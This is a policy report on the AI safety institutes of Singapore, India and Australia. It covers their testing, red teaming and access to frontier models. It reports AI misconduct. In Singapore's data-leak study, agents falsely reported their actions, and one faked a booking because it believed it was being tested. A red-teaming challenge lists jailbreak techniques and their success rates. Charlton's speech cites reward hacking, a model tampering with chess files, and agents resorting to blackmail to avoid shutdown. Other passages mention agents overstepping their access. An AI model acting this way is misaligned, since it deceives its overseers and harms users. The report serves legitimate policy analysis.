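Singapore's IMDA signed an MoU with Microsoft on 12 June, and The Straits Times reported it before midnight in Singapore. The American letter reached Anthropic early on 13 June, Singapore time, so the agreement was not a response to the order, although Mythos had already caused concern about what frontier models could do.

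The two sides plan joint research on AI agents and evaluation methods, including multilingual safety tests, according to TechNode Global. They will exchange findings. They also plan a framework for how governments and infrastructure operators could obtain frontier models for purposes such as safety and security testing. The Singapore AISI will take part in this work, which includes a joint white paper on what those users need and what model providers have to consider.

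Singapore is thus trying to influence the rules of access as well as asking for access. A white paper will not bind Anthropic or OpenAI, let alone the Commerce Department. But Microsoft develops its own models, distributes other companies' models and was a Glasswing partner, so it has experience of both providing and receiving access.

Singapore's other agreements fit its policy of dealing with several providers. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership meant to support the national AI strategy. Google DeepMind is working with IMDA on multilingual and multimodal safety benchmarks, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Such benchmarks can improve testing without giving Singapore early access to a model.

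The agreement closest to the institute's work came on 14 October, when Anthropic signed an MoU with the digital development ministry. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* adds that the exchanges will involve Singapore's AI safety, security and assurance institutions and cover testing standards and incident response. Evaluation is therefore more explicit here than in the Australian text, but an exchange about how to test models does not amount to a right to test one before its release.

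Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology firm, will provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products with it, according to Anthropic. This commercial agreement gives the IndiaAI Safety Institute no role, so it is not equivalent to the Australian or Singaporean MoUs.

### Whether companies can replace the larger institutes

A small institute might conclude that it no longer needs UK AISI or CAISI if it can deal with developers directly. This view has some merit, because only the developer of a closed model can provide access to it. British testers who have been allowed to examine Mythos cannot simply pass it on to Singapore, and Australia's defenders got the model from Anthropic's programme, not from another country's institute.

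But the company sets the terms of access. Anthropic decided which organisations could join Glasswing, when and on what conditions. It also decides which of its findings to share, and a developer has an interest in how its product appears. In September, more than five months after Australia signed its MoU, Bradshaw told the inquiry that ASD was learning about abnormal behaviour by AI agents largely from the media and "voluntary conversations". The Australian AISI may have heard more than ASD, but the country's cyber-intelligence agency clearly did not consider the existing arrangements enough.

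The US government can also override Anthropic's terms, as it did in June. Since then, Anthropic has promised US government partners expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside testers, and computing power for government research. These commitments will probably widen the gap between American testers and everyone else. A small country's agreement with Anthropic cannot guarantee that the US government will allow similar access abroad.

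Help from a larger foreign institute has some of the same weaknesses. UK AISI's staff are mostly foreigners under American law, and the order made no known exception for them. But an institute's published findings remain available after access to a model is lost. Australian organisations could still read the British assessment of Mythos on 13 June, when nobody in Australia could use the model. UK AISI also has testing experience that a company has less reason to share, particularly on how to find faults in the company's own claims.

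Direct agreements are therefore more useful for supplementing help from larger institutes than for replacing it. Bradshaw suggested that Australia could go further and legally require companies to give the government early access for testing. This would make access depend less on a company's goodwill, but an American company could not comply if the US government had forbidden it to share the model.

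## Singapore's institute: applications, agents and languages

Most of the Singapore AISI's published tests don't require early access to a model. Its staff study how AI products and agents behave in ordinary use, and whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore chose these subjects before Britain renamed its institute. On 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming, the minister Josephine Teo announced three projects at the AI summit in Paris, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. They were a pilot for testing generative AI applications, the ten-language test with Japan, and the results of a challenge on cultural bias.

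### Remit and division of work

The Singapore AISI says its task is to drive the country's AI testing and help fill gaps in the science of AI safety. The Digital Trust Centre's technical work and IMDA's policy work overlap, because IMDA has also written testing guides and organised two international challenges. In its *Challenge Report* (2026) with Terra Systems, IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveler". As an economic developer, it has a lasting reason to care whether businesses trust AI enough to use it.

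The institute's description of itself gives no role to the Cyber Security Agency, the government body responsible for national cyber security, and no document was found that divides AI testing between the two. In October 2026, IMDA set up a separate taskforce to defend the telecommunications and media sector against AI-enabled attacks. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the taskforce's more than 20 members will share intelligence on new attack techniques and publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. No role for the institute in the taskforce was found. UK AISI, by contrast, measures models' hacking skills itself.

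### What changed in the institute's priorities

An undated page from the Digital Trust Centre lists four "initial areas of interest": testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance and policy. Content assurance includes telling AI-generated material from human work and tracing harmful material to its source. The word "initial" suggests that the list dates from before 2025.

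The three headings in the current description are technical testing, societal impact studies and international partnerships. Testing now concentrates on languages and cultures and on AI agents. The societal studies, which are not in the older list, examine emotional dependency on AI and "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. Content assurance and safe model design are no longer core areas, although the centre may still fund research on both.

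The older page included a warning that failures of large companies' models could affect national security. The current description does not mention national security, cyberattacks or weapons. If Singapore had been following London or Washington, one would expect it to have added references to security. Singapore also kept the word "safety". IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026), published a year after the British renaming, criticises many safety frameworks for assuming text-only models and English-language benchmarks.

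### Whether agents can do office work without leaking data

In the Network's July 2025 exercise, part of which Singapore led, agents often mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singapore and South Korean institutes then studied this problem specifically. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gave the first results in January, from 660 runs across 11 tasks. The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, followed in June, with 720 runs across 12 tasks and a different set of models.

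The tasks were routine and included welcoming new employees, handling refunds, moving code from a private repository to a public one, and booking a flight. In one task, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also included a reminder that the agent's employer was considering suing that company. A safe agent would send the summary to all five people but the reminder only to its three colleagues.

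Each agent worked in a loop, reasoning about the next step, using a tool such as email or a database, and reading the result. Another model played the user and, with different instructions, graded the record of each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The designers made these criteria as factual as they could, asking, for example, whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained anything sensitive. If an agent never sent the email, the grader marked the criterion "not applicable", so the agent could not score well on safety by failing to do its job.

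The institutes agreed on the tasks and criteria but built their testing environments independently. The percentages below combine the counts they reported for all 12 tasks, excluding runs that did not finish within a set number of steps or messages, or that gave the grader nothing to assess.

| Agent | Fully correct (Singapore / Korea) | Fully safe (Singapore / Korea) | Both (Singapore / Korea) |
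|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (large, closed) | 54.3% / 55.8% | 49.1% / 48.7% | 19.0% / 17.5% |
| Model B (large, closed) | 66.1% / 50.8% | 80.9% / 77.5% | 47.8% / 33.3% |
| Model C (large, open) | 57.1% / 46.7% | 46.4% / 43.1% | 21.4% / 22.5% |

Even the best agent did the whole job safely less than half the time. This is a strict standard, since missing one criterion out of perhaps ten fails the run, and the agents met most individual criteria. But one failure, such as emailing a password to the wrong person, can harm a company even if the agent meets every other criterion.

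Correct runs were also less likely to be safe. In Singapore's runs, Model A was fully correct 54 per cent of the time and fully safe 49 per cent of the time. It was both in 19 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 27 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. In one task, a pushy customer demanded the names and prices of a shop's suppliers. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met every correctness criterion on that task but broke at least one safety criterion in every run.

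The records of the runs also contained stranger failures, in which agents gave false reports of what had happened. One agent handling a refund noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, revealed it to the customer, and then reported that it had withheld it. Another clicked a payment button, described a confirmation page that had never appeared, and added two unbooked flights to the user's calendar. These false reports resemble what researchers studying loss of control look for, but the study was not designed to test whether an agent was hiding anything, and ordinary hallucination would explain both cases.

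In the flight-booking task, a few agents remarked that they seemed to be in a test, and one of them made up a reservation for that reason.

The two institutes' scores for the same model on the same tasks differ by up to 15 percentage points, even though both used the same grader model. In the January round, human reviewers disagreed with 18 per cent of the safety verdicts they checked. Model B ranks as safest in both environments, and that result is fairly secure, but small differences between Models A and C are not reliable.

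### The red-teaming challenge of January 2026

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. IMDA's first red-teaming challenge, in November 2024, was about bias. *Identifying bias stereotypes through red teaming* (IMDA, 2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes. IMDA and the technology company Terra Systems changed the subject to data leaks for the second challenge.

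More than 80 people from 14 countries came to Singapore. Partner institutions in each country chose the participants. The partners included the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. India could therefore take part without belonging to the Network, whose representatives attended as observers.

Participants had three hours to make seven simulated applications reveal hidden text or act improperly, both in English and in a language of their own country. The applications included a vending machine assistant, a coding tool and an invoice processor. They ran on two fairly small open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Singapore's SEA-LION. Every participant succeeded against at least one application in each language, but only six succeeded against all seven in both. The organisers calculated success rates from the total number of attempts.

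| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in phrasing that the system does not recognise | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Altering the spelling or encoding of words | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA and Terra Systems concluded that English safeguards do not protect applications in other languages. The spelling and encoding attacks strongly support this conclusion. The other evidence is mixed, as one gap is about a single point and another is in the opposite direction. The same people attacked the same applications in both languages, so practice may have affected the scores. The organisers had also left one application without any meaningful safeguards. None of the results can be generalised to the leading closed models.

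Vietnamese participants quickly found a weakness in the Vietnamese applications, but had much less success when they tried the same approach on applications in other languages, including Malay. This smaller observation may matter more to Singapore's neighbours, because it means that governments in the region cannot assume a test in one language will find the faults in another, even a neighbouring one. British and American testers are unlikely to test in each of these languages for them.

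### The argument for testing whole systems

Most evaluation research concerns models, but people use systems, which are complete products that add a company's data, filters and tools to a model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that a system's risks differ from those of its model. A model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund. A model's high score on a public benchmark is poor evidence of how the chatbot or agent will behave, because each added part can cause failures or prevent them.

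The institute adapted its method from an IMDA guide for testing applications:

1. Testers choose the risks by asking what the system can do, what its safeguards miss and how much harm each failure would cause.
2. They build a realistic environment, with the tools, memory and filters that real users would meet, but isolated from live services.
3. They construct data that resembles real use. A system that writes up medical notes needs summaries of consultations, not multiple-choice questions.
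4. They set metrics for the result and for how the system reached it. An agent with a fixed procedure should follow the steps in order, whereas a more open-ended one should not lose marks for taking an unexpected route.
5. They combine kinds of scoring: fixed rules for objective points, a model for matters of meaning, and human experts where automated methods fall short.

There is no universal pass mark. The institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and comparing the rest with an earlier version of the system or with human performance.

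The argument for testing systems is sound when a hospital or bank is deciding whether to deploy one, but it is much weaker for frontier risk. A bank's chatbot may refuse every question about nerve agents because of the bank's own filter. Someone who downloads the same model, or uses it through another product, would not face that filter. Testers therefore have to examine the model itself to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon. The institute presents system tests as an addition to model tests.

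System testing also suits a country with limited access to unreleased models. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said in October 2026 that Singapore does not get priority access to the company's unreleased models, Koh reports. A business that wants its own chatbot checked has good reason to give testers access to it. In the pilot that Teo announced in Paris, 17 organisations worked with 16 testing firms, according to *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* by AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA. By May 2026 the pilot's successor, a permanent "sandbox", had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026).

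### The Singapore Consensus and loss of control

Singapore's main contribution on frontier risk is a research agenda. IMDA brought scientists, companies and officials together in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on which AI safety problems most need work.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The part on control includes a subsection on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made resilience a fourth part in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, arguing that growing numbers of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. They also gave more urgency to open models, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion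 report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

Loss of control has a prominent place in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and describe models' recognition of tests as already a major obstacle to safety testing in practice. They also call for clear limits on abilities that could undermine human control, and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

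IMDA staff provided most of the secretariat for the Consensus, while the lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. Singapore has convened research on this risk, but no tests for it by the Singapore AISI were found. Such tests, which UK AISI has run, give a model the opportunity to deceive its supervisors, sabotage its work or avoid shutdown, and measure how often it does so.

The agenda may still influence what others fund and test. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, an unusually wide group that includes staff from UK AISI, the Japanese and South Korean institutes, India's IT ministry, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. None appears to be from CAISI. Singapore can bring Chinese and American developers together to discuss loss of control, which CAISI probably cannot do because its mandate treats Chinese models largely as products of an adversary.

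### Standards and accredited testing firms

In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and red teaming. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind and reports that more than 35 national bodies were to discuss it in Singapore that month. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, lists its status as "AWI TS", meaning that work on a technical specification has begun but countries still have to agree on the text. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

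Singapore has moved faster to accredit the firms that test AI systems. Teo announced the programme on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation, not the institute, runs it. Assessors examine a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation lasts a year. The first five firms, named in October, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. People from three of them had contributed to the 2026 Consensus.

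Accreditation applies to the testing firm, not the products it tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover emergent risks or later changes to the product. Those exclusions are reasonable for a commercial service, but they include much of what makes frontier models worrying.

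On the same day, IMDA published a kit for testing agents, based partly on groundwork by the Singapore AISI. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), the kit checks which tools and information an agent used and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited recent incidents to explain why it was needed. In one, an experimental OpenAI agent had reached non-public information in an Australian government system. In another, an agent trying to book a gym class had found a flaw in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. An agent that oversteps its permissions is, in a small way, out of its user's control, so this kind of product testing begins to overlap with work on frontier risk.

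### How much of the work concerns frontier risk

The institute's current description lists four testing projects: multilingual tests of agents with the Network, translations of safety benchmarks with Japan, a comparison of automated judges with Canada, and the data-leak study with South Korea. None is designed to measure help with weapons, hacking skill or loss of control. Some of the multilingual tests include criminal requests, such as one for a fake identity, but these are closer to everyday crime than to catastrophe. On this evidence, nearly all of Singapore's published testing concerns the reliability of deployed products, and the institute addresses frontier risk mainly through the Consensus. It may also do unpublished work.

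That balance in testing was much the same before the British and American changes. The main difference since then is that testers focus more on agents and data leaks and less on bias. Britain told its institute not to work on bias in February 2025, and IMDA dropped bias from its next red-teaming challenge, but the Singapore AISI still lists biased and culturally insensitive outputs among the faults it tests for. The rapid spread of agents in 2025 is a simpler explanation for the new emphasis than British influence.

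Singapore paid more attention to frontier risk in its work outside testing. The first meeting on the Consensus took place two months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The 2026 agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic could lead Singapore to address frontier risk in its testing too.

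## India's institute: a dispersed body outside the network

The Indian government designed the IndiaAI Safety Institute as a small centre with partners around the country, and had not finished setting it up by late 2026. The institute shares Singapore's interest in languages and everyday applications, but Singapore has led joint tests through the Network, and India is not a member.

### A hub in the ministry and cells elsewhere

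The hub is the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission. In IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), officials described the institute as "incubated" by the Mission. At an earlier consultation, participants agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers. Several suggested a hub-and-spoke structure because it could represent the regions better, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*.

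IndiaAI called for partners on 9 May 2025 and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Universities, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could each submit one proposal, setting out their expertise and where they could help. Each successful applicant would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The institute would divide the work among the cells, change their tasks as needs changed, and fund them through grants-in-aid (conditional government grants). Applicants had to send questions to a fellow's e-mail account at the ministry, which may mean that the hub had few staff of its own. No list of the chosen partners was found, so it is unclear which universities, if any, host a cell.

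The design suits a country with many languages, since a cell in Chennai can recruit Tamil speakers more easily than an office in Delhi can. It is less suitable for testing an unreleased frontier model, because the developer would have to trust every cell that handled the model and would probably prefer to deal with one secure team.

### What existed by late 2026

The best-documented projects are older than the institute. On 20 December 2024, six weeks before the minister announced the institute, the government said in an answer to the upper house that it had selected projects on subjects such as explainable AI (methods of showing why a system gave its answer) and tools for auditing algorithms (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

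Ease My Prep, a website for civil service candidates, names some of the projects and the institutions running them. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi works on federated learning, in which several hospitals, for example, train a shared model on their own records and send only the resulting updates to a central server. The Defence Institute of Advanced Technology works on explainable AI for security. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras work on Saakshya, a framework for detecting deepfakes.

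IIT Jodhpur also works on machine unlearning, which removes the effect of some training data from a model without retraining the whole model, as the Atlantic Council explained. A bank could use it to remove the records of customers who withdraw consent. In principle, a developer could also use it to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so the project may also help against frontier risk.

The Atlantic Council counted 13 projects in autumn 2025. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, gave the same number on 7 October 2026. The teams may have made progress, but the number had not grown for about a year. Limited funding is one possible reason. If the Mission spent the whole five-year budget of its Safe & Trusted AI pillar on these 13 projects, each would receive an average of about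 16 million rupees (less than US$200,000), and nothing would be left for a central staff.

IndiaAI's mandate for the institute begins with research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems. It also covers frameworks for governing AI, training, and preparing India for the next generation of AI systems. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute's tools and frameworks as still under development. In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said India had yet to produce an AI safety benchmark. We found no evaluation of a frontier model by the institute.

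Official accounts differ even on whether the institute exists. In November 2025 the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, wrote that the Mission had set it up. Three months later, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government briefing paper from the Press Information Bureau, listed it among the new bodies that an expert committee had recommended. In October Shrivastava said that the Mission would add projects after the institute's "formal constitution". That same month *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), a commentary in the Hindustan Times, called on the government to create one. The most likely explanation is that the name covers both a grant programme that is already running and an organisation that the government has yet to set up formally.

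### Bias, deepfakes and evidence of harm

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, give the fullest account of the institute's intended work. The ministry appointed the committee in July 2025 to review more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft. The committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, train people and advise policymakers and companies. Sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would keep enforcement powers.

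The committee listed six kinds of risk: malicious uses such as deepfakes, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It called harmful deepfakes a "growing menace" and asked for immediate action. It also wanted evaluation datasets that represent India's population. A test built on American names and categories would not show whether a lending model penalises applicants from a particular caste. The government's December 2025 summary of the guidelines gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as its examples of risk (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

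The committee's standard of evidence was closer to the US position than this list suggests. Lutnick had told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", while the Indian committee wanted a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm" and advised regulators to prioritise real and present harm. Taken literally, the Indian standard is stricter, because testers can demonstrate that a model would help someone make a nerve agent before anyone has been poisoned. But the committee did not apply it that strictly, since it also recommended research and simulation exercises to anticipate future risks. The two differed more in the subjects they emphasised, since Lutnick's examples were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, whereas the Indian committee was at least as concerned with deepfakes and unfair decisions.

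The evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents. Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, which a central system could search. Companies could report incidents confidentially and without risking penalties, and policymakers would use patterns in the incidents to revise their view of the risks. The committee also wanted the system to hold classified intelligence on cyberattacks and disinformation. It suggested the police could work with the institute on risk frameworks for power grids and nuclear plants.

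| Subject | In the Indian guidelines | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Prominent | Excluded since February 2025 | Only political slant in adversaries' models |
| Deepfakes | Prominent | Shared in part, through work on child abuse images and fraud | Not among its six tasks |
| Indian languages and data | Prominent | Outside its mandate | Outside its mandate |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Shared | Shared |
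| Loss of control | Included | Shared | Not among its six tasks; issued joint guidance in October 2026 |

Cyberattacks are therefore the easiest subject for India to work on with both larger institutes. Indian researchers can no longer expect much help on bias from UK AISI, which did little work on the subject even before it was renamed. Singapore is now a more natural partner, since its institute still tests for biased outputs and has worked on tests in Hindi.

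India could work with UK AISI on loss of control. The Indian committee warned that AI agents might coordinate through covert protocols. It also recommended human approval at critical decision points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers for systems such as trading algorithms that act too fast for a person to supervise. These safeguards limit what a deployed system can do, but they do not show whether a model would try to get around them. UK AISI has tests for this, but India has not published any.

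### The AI Impact Summit

From 16 to 21 February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* reports about 600,000 attendees and delegations from more than 100 countries. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the summit's seven themes. Before the summit, the Atlantic Council noted that the IndiaAI Safety Institute was absent from the agenda, and no record was found of the institute having a role at the event.

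*India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026) argues that India wanted to move the global discussion from a narrow concern with safety towards development and deployment. Earlier hosts had already begun this shift. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, recounts that the organisers in Seoul added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in 2024 and that France concentrated on economic opportunity in 2025. Indian prime minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, which ended three days before Britain renamed its institute.

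Nachiappan reports that safety discussions in New Delhi covered testing mechanisms, common standards and the exchange of evidence, with an emphasis on tools suited to developing economies. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post on a government website, describes a session at which ministers and safety experts considered how developing countries could shape safety standards together instead of taking rules from others. The more concrete outcomes were commercial, including more than US$250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

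The summit's declaration came late. On 23 February Nachiappan wrote that governments had not yet finalised and released it, but by 2 March the Indian government was promoting it as a landmark. Sources disagree on how many countries endorsed it, and no official list was found to settle the number. The total of more than 100 counts delegations at the summit, not endorsements. The clearest official statement found on the summit's approach to safety is from Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva in July that the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. No commitment to test frontier models and no task for the institute were found among the summit's reported outcomes.

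In April 2026 the government set up the high-level coordinating group that Ravindran's committee had recommended, and added economics to its name and duties. Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* lists ten members, led by the IT minister and including the chief economic adviser and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The group will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and assess their effects on jobs. The institute has no seat on the group, and the committee had not proposed one, but it had expected the institute to supply the group with risk assessments.

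### Who responded to cyber-capable models

India's practical response to models such as Mythos came from CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyber incidents. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, described its work to parliament in July 2026, according to Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). CERT-In issued an advisory on cyber risks from frontier AI in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May it published a blueprint for defending infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. In June it required equipment makers and technology providers to adopt protections such as AI-assisted security testing and continuous monitoring.

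In June and July, CERT-In also ran ten exercises on attacks driven by frontier AI, for 1,470 people from 345 organisations in sectors including power, banking and health. The report of Prasada's answer does not mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

This division of work affects whom foreign institutes would approach. If UK AISI or CAISI wanted to warn India about a model's hacking skills, the obvious recipient would be CERT-In, which already works with foreign agencies and co-signed a French-led report on the cyber risks of AI in February 2025. But CERT-In's published measures concern defence. They could help a power company prepare for an attack and still leave the government without an assessment of how capable the newest model is, which an AI safety institute would normally provide.

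Frontier models have also begun to affect regulation. In 2025 Ravindran's committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. In September 2026 IT ministry sources still contrasted India's focus on applications with other countries' worries about frontier models, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). They added that the government was tightening its rules on reporting incidents. In October Shrivastava cited Mythos, and attacks by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails.

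The next day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes the planned paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, which would build legal requirements into the design of AI systems. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

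### Why India is outside the Network

No official explanation for India's absence was found. In the most relevant official document, from November 2025, Ravindran's committee recommended that the institute "anchor India's participation" in global forums such as the Network, and represent India's views on scale, diversity and inclusion there. The committee made this recommendation nine months after Britain renamed its institute and five months after the American change, so neither change had deterred it. The Network dropped "safety" from its own name in December 2025.

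India was not in the Network at the start because it had not joined the 2024 Seoul statement of intent, but this does not explain why it stayed out. Kenya belongs to the Network even though it is not among the signatories that IDSA lists. The lack of a formally constituted institute does not fully explain India's absence either, because Australia had a seat for more than a year before its own institute opened. A country with neither a signature nor an institute may have had a weaker claim to join, but no rule saying so was found.

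In Geneva, Singh said that the global dialogue on governing AI must take place at the United Nations, and that developing countries first had to close gaps in their capacity. Shrivastava argued in October that the US and China should not settle safety rules without India and other countries. Neither Indian official was reported as mentioning the Network. Both positions are compatible with joining it, since its members compare testing methods and do not write binding rules.

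Two broader accounts of Indian diplomacy are plausible, but neither was written to explain India's absence from the Network. Nachiappan sees India's talk of democratising AI partly as a hedge against rules written by advanced economies, which make up most of the Network. Chaudhuri (2024) wrote in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, published two months before the Network's first meeting, that India rarely does things the way others think it ought to.

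No record was found that anyone raised Indian membership at the February summit, although the Network had planned to meet there. Officials may have discussed it privately. If India wants to join, completing the institute would at least give the other members a technical team to work with.

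## Australia's institute: from advice to a planned regulator

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name and more than five months after the US did. By July 2026 Australia had a team testing frontier models, while India, which had announced its institute earlier, was still setting it up late that year. In September Australian officials learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. In November the Australian government proposed a regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies, with technical help from the institute.

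### Why Australia chose a safety institute

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton, expected AI to bring investment, higher productivity and better living standards. They wanted the institute to assess the risks as the technology changed, so that Australians could use it with confidence. The institute would evaluate new capabilities, share what it learned and help agencies act in time.

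The ministers did not explain why they used the word "safety", but the choice is easy to understand. Australia had promised a safety institute at Seoul in May 2024, and the Network still had the word in its own name and would keep it for another two weeks. The government also used "safe" in a more domestic sense than the Bletchley summit had. Ayres and Charlton linked the institute to restrictions on deepfake pornography, "nudify" apps and undetectable online stalking tools, so "security" would have been an odd name for it.

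The National AI Plan followed in December. In the plan's chapter on the institute, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources distinguishes "upstream" risks from "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from what models can do and how developers build and train them, such as a model's knowledge of pathogens. Downstream harms are what people experience when someone uses a system, such as a welfare chatbot wrongly telling a claimant not to apply. The institute produces technical findings on upstream risks and monitors downstream harms, which includes helping regulators uphold legal standards of fairness. Its remit is therefore wider on fairness than that of UK AISI, which British ministers had told not to focus on bias.

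At first it was unclear whether the institute would enforce anything. In November 2025 Ayres and Charlton promised that it would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. The December plan instead had it give independent advice to existing regulators, who would remain responsible for harms in their own fields and report gaps in the law to the institute. The Department of Home Affairs would lead national security policy on AI, so much of Australia's security work stayed outside the institute, whereas Britain had brought a criminal misuse team into UK AISI.

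According to the Australian AISI's *About us*, the institute belongs to the industry department and has three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks, and to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. Its technical partners include ASD, the cyber-intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. The National AI Centre, which promotes responsible adoption, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

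### Everyday harms and frontier risks

Charlton gave the fullest account of the institute's purpose in *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech to researchers in Sydney. He described two "horizons". The near one covers children's use of chatbots, AI in medical devices, surveillance of workers and automated decisions about welfare. Australia already has consumer, medical and workplace regulators for such problems.

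Later that month Ayres, Leigh and Charlton announced a set of AI safety priorities, nearly all on the near horizon. Fraser (2026), who welcomed the government's renewed interest in AI governance, lists them:

- a digital duty of care
- further privacy reform
- safety at work
- consumer risks such as surveillance pricing
- rules for automated decisions by government

The far horizon consists of frontier risks: systems that act with less human oversight, help for people seeking biological weapons, chatbots that influence the beliefs of millions and, "above all", misalignment. Charlton gave three examples of misalignment. In 2016, an OpenAI system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect them and never finished the race. In a later experiment, a leading model that was losing to a strong chess engine altered the files that recorded the positions of the pieces.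 In a stress test set in a fictional company, an AI agent learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down. The agent resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials.

Charlton acknowledged that researchers had designed the scenario behind the blackmail figure to provoke that behaviour, and that nobody had observed it in real use. The figure therefore shows that a model can act this way under pressure, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary office.

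Charlton also argued that governments have to respond to frontier risks they "cannot yet fully evidence", because waiting for undeniable evidence might mean acting too late. Peter Kyle had made a similar argument for UK AISI in February 2025, so Australia is closer to Britain on this point, despite the institutes' different names. Charlton's position is almost the opposite of Lutnick's instruction that CAISI should concentrate on demonstrable risks, and it goes further than the Indian committee's call for empirical evidence of harm.

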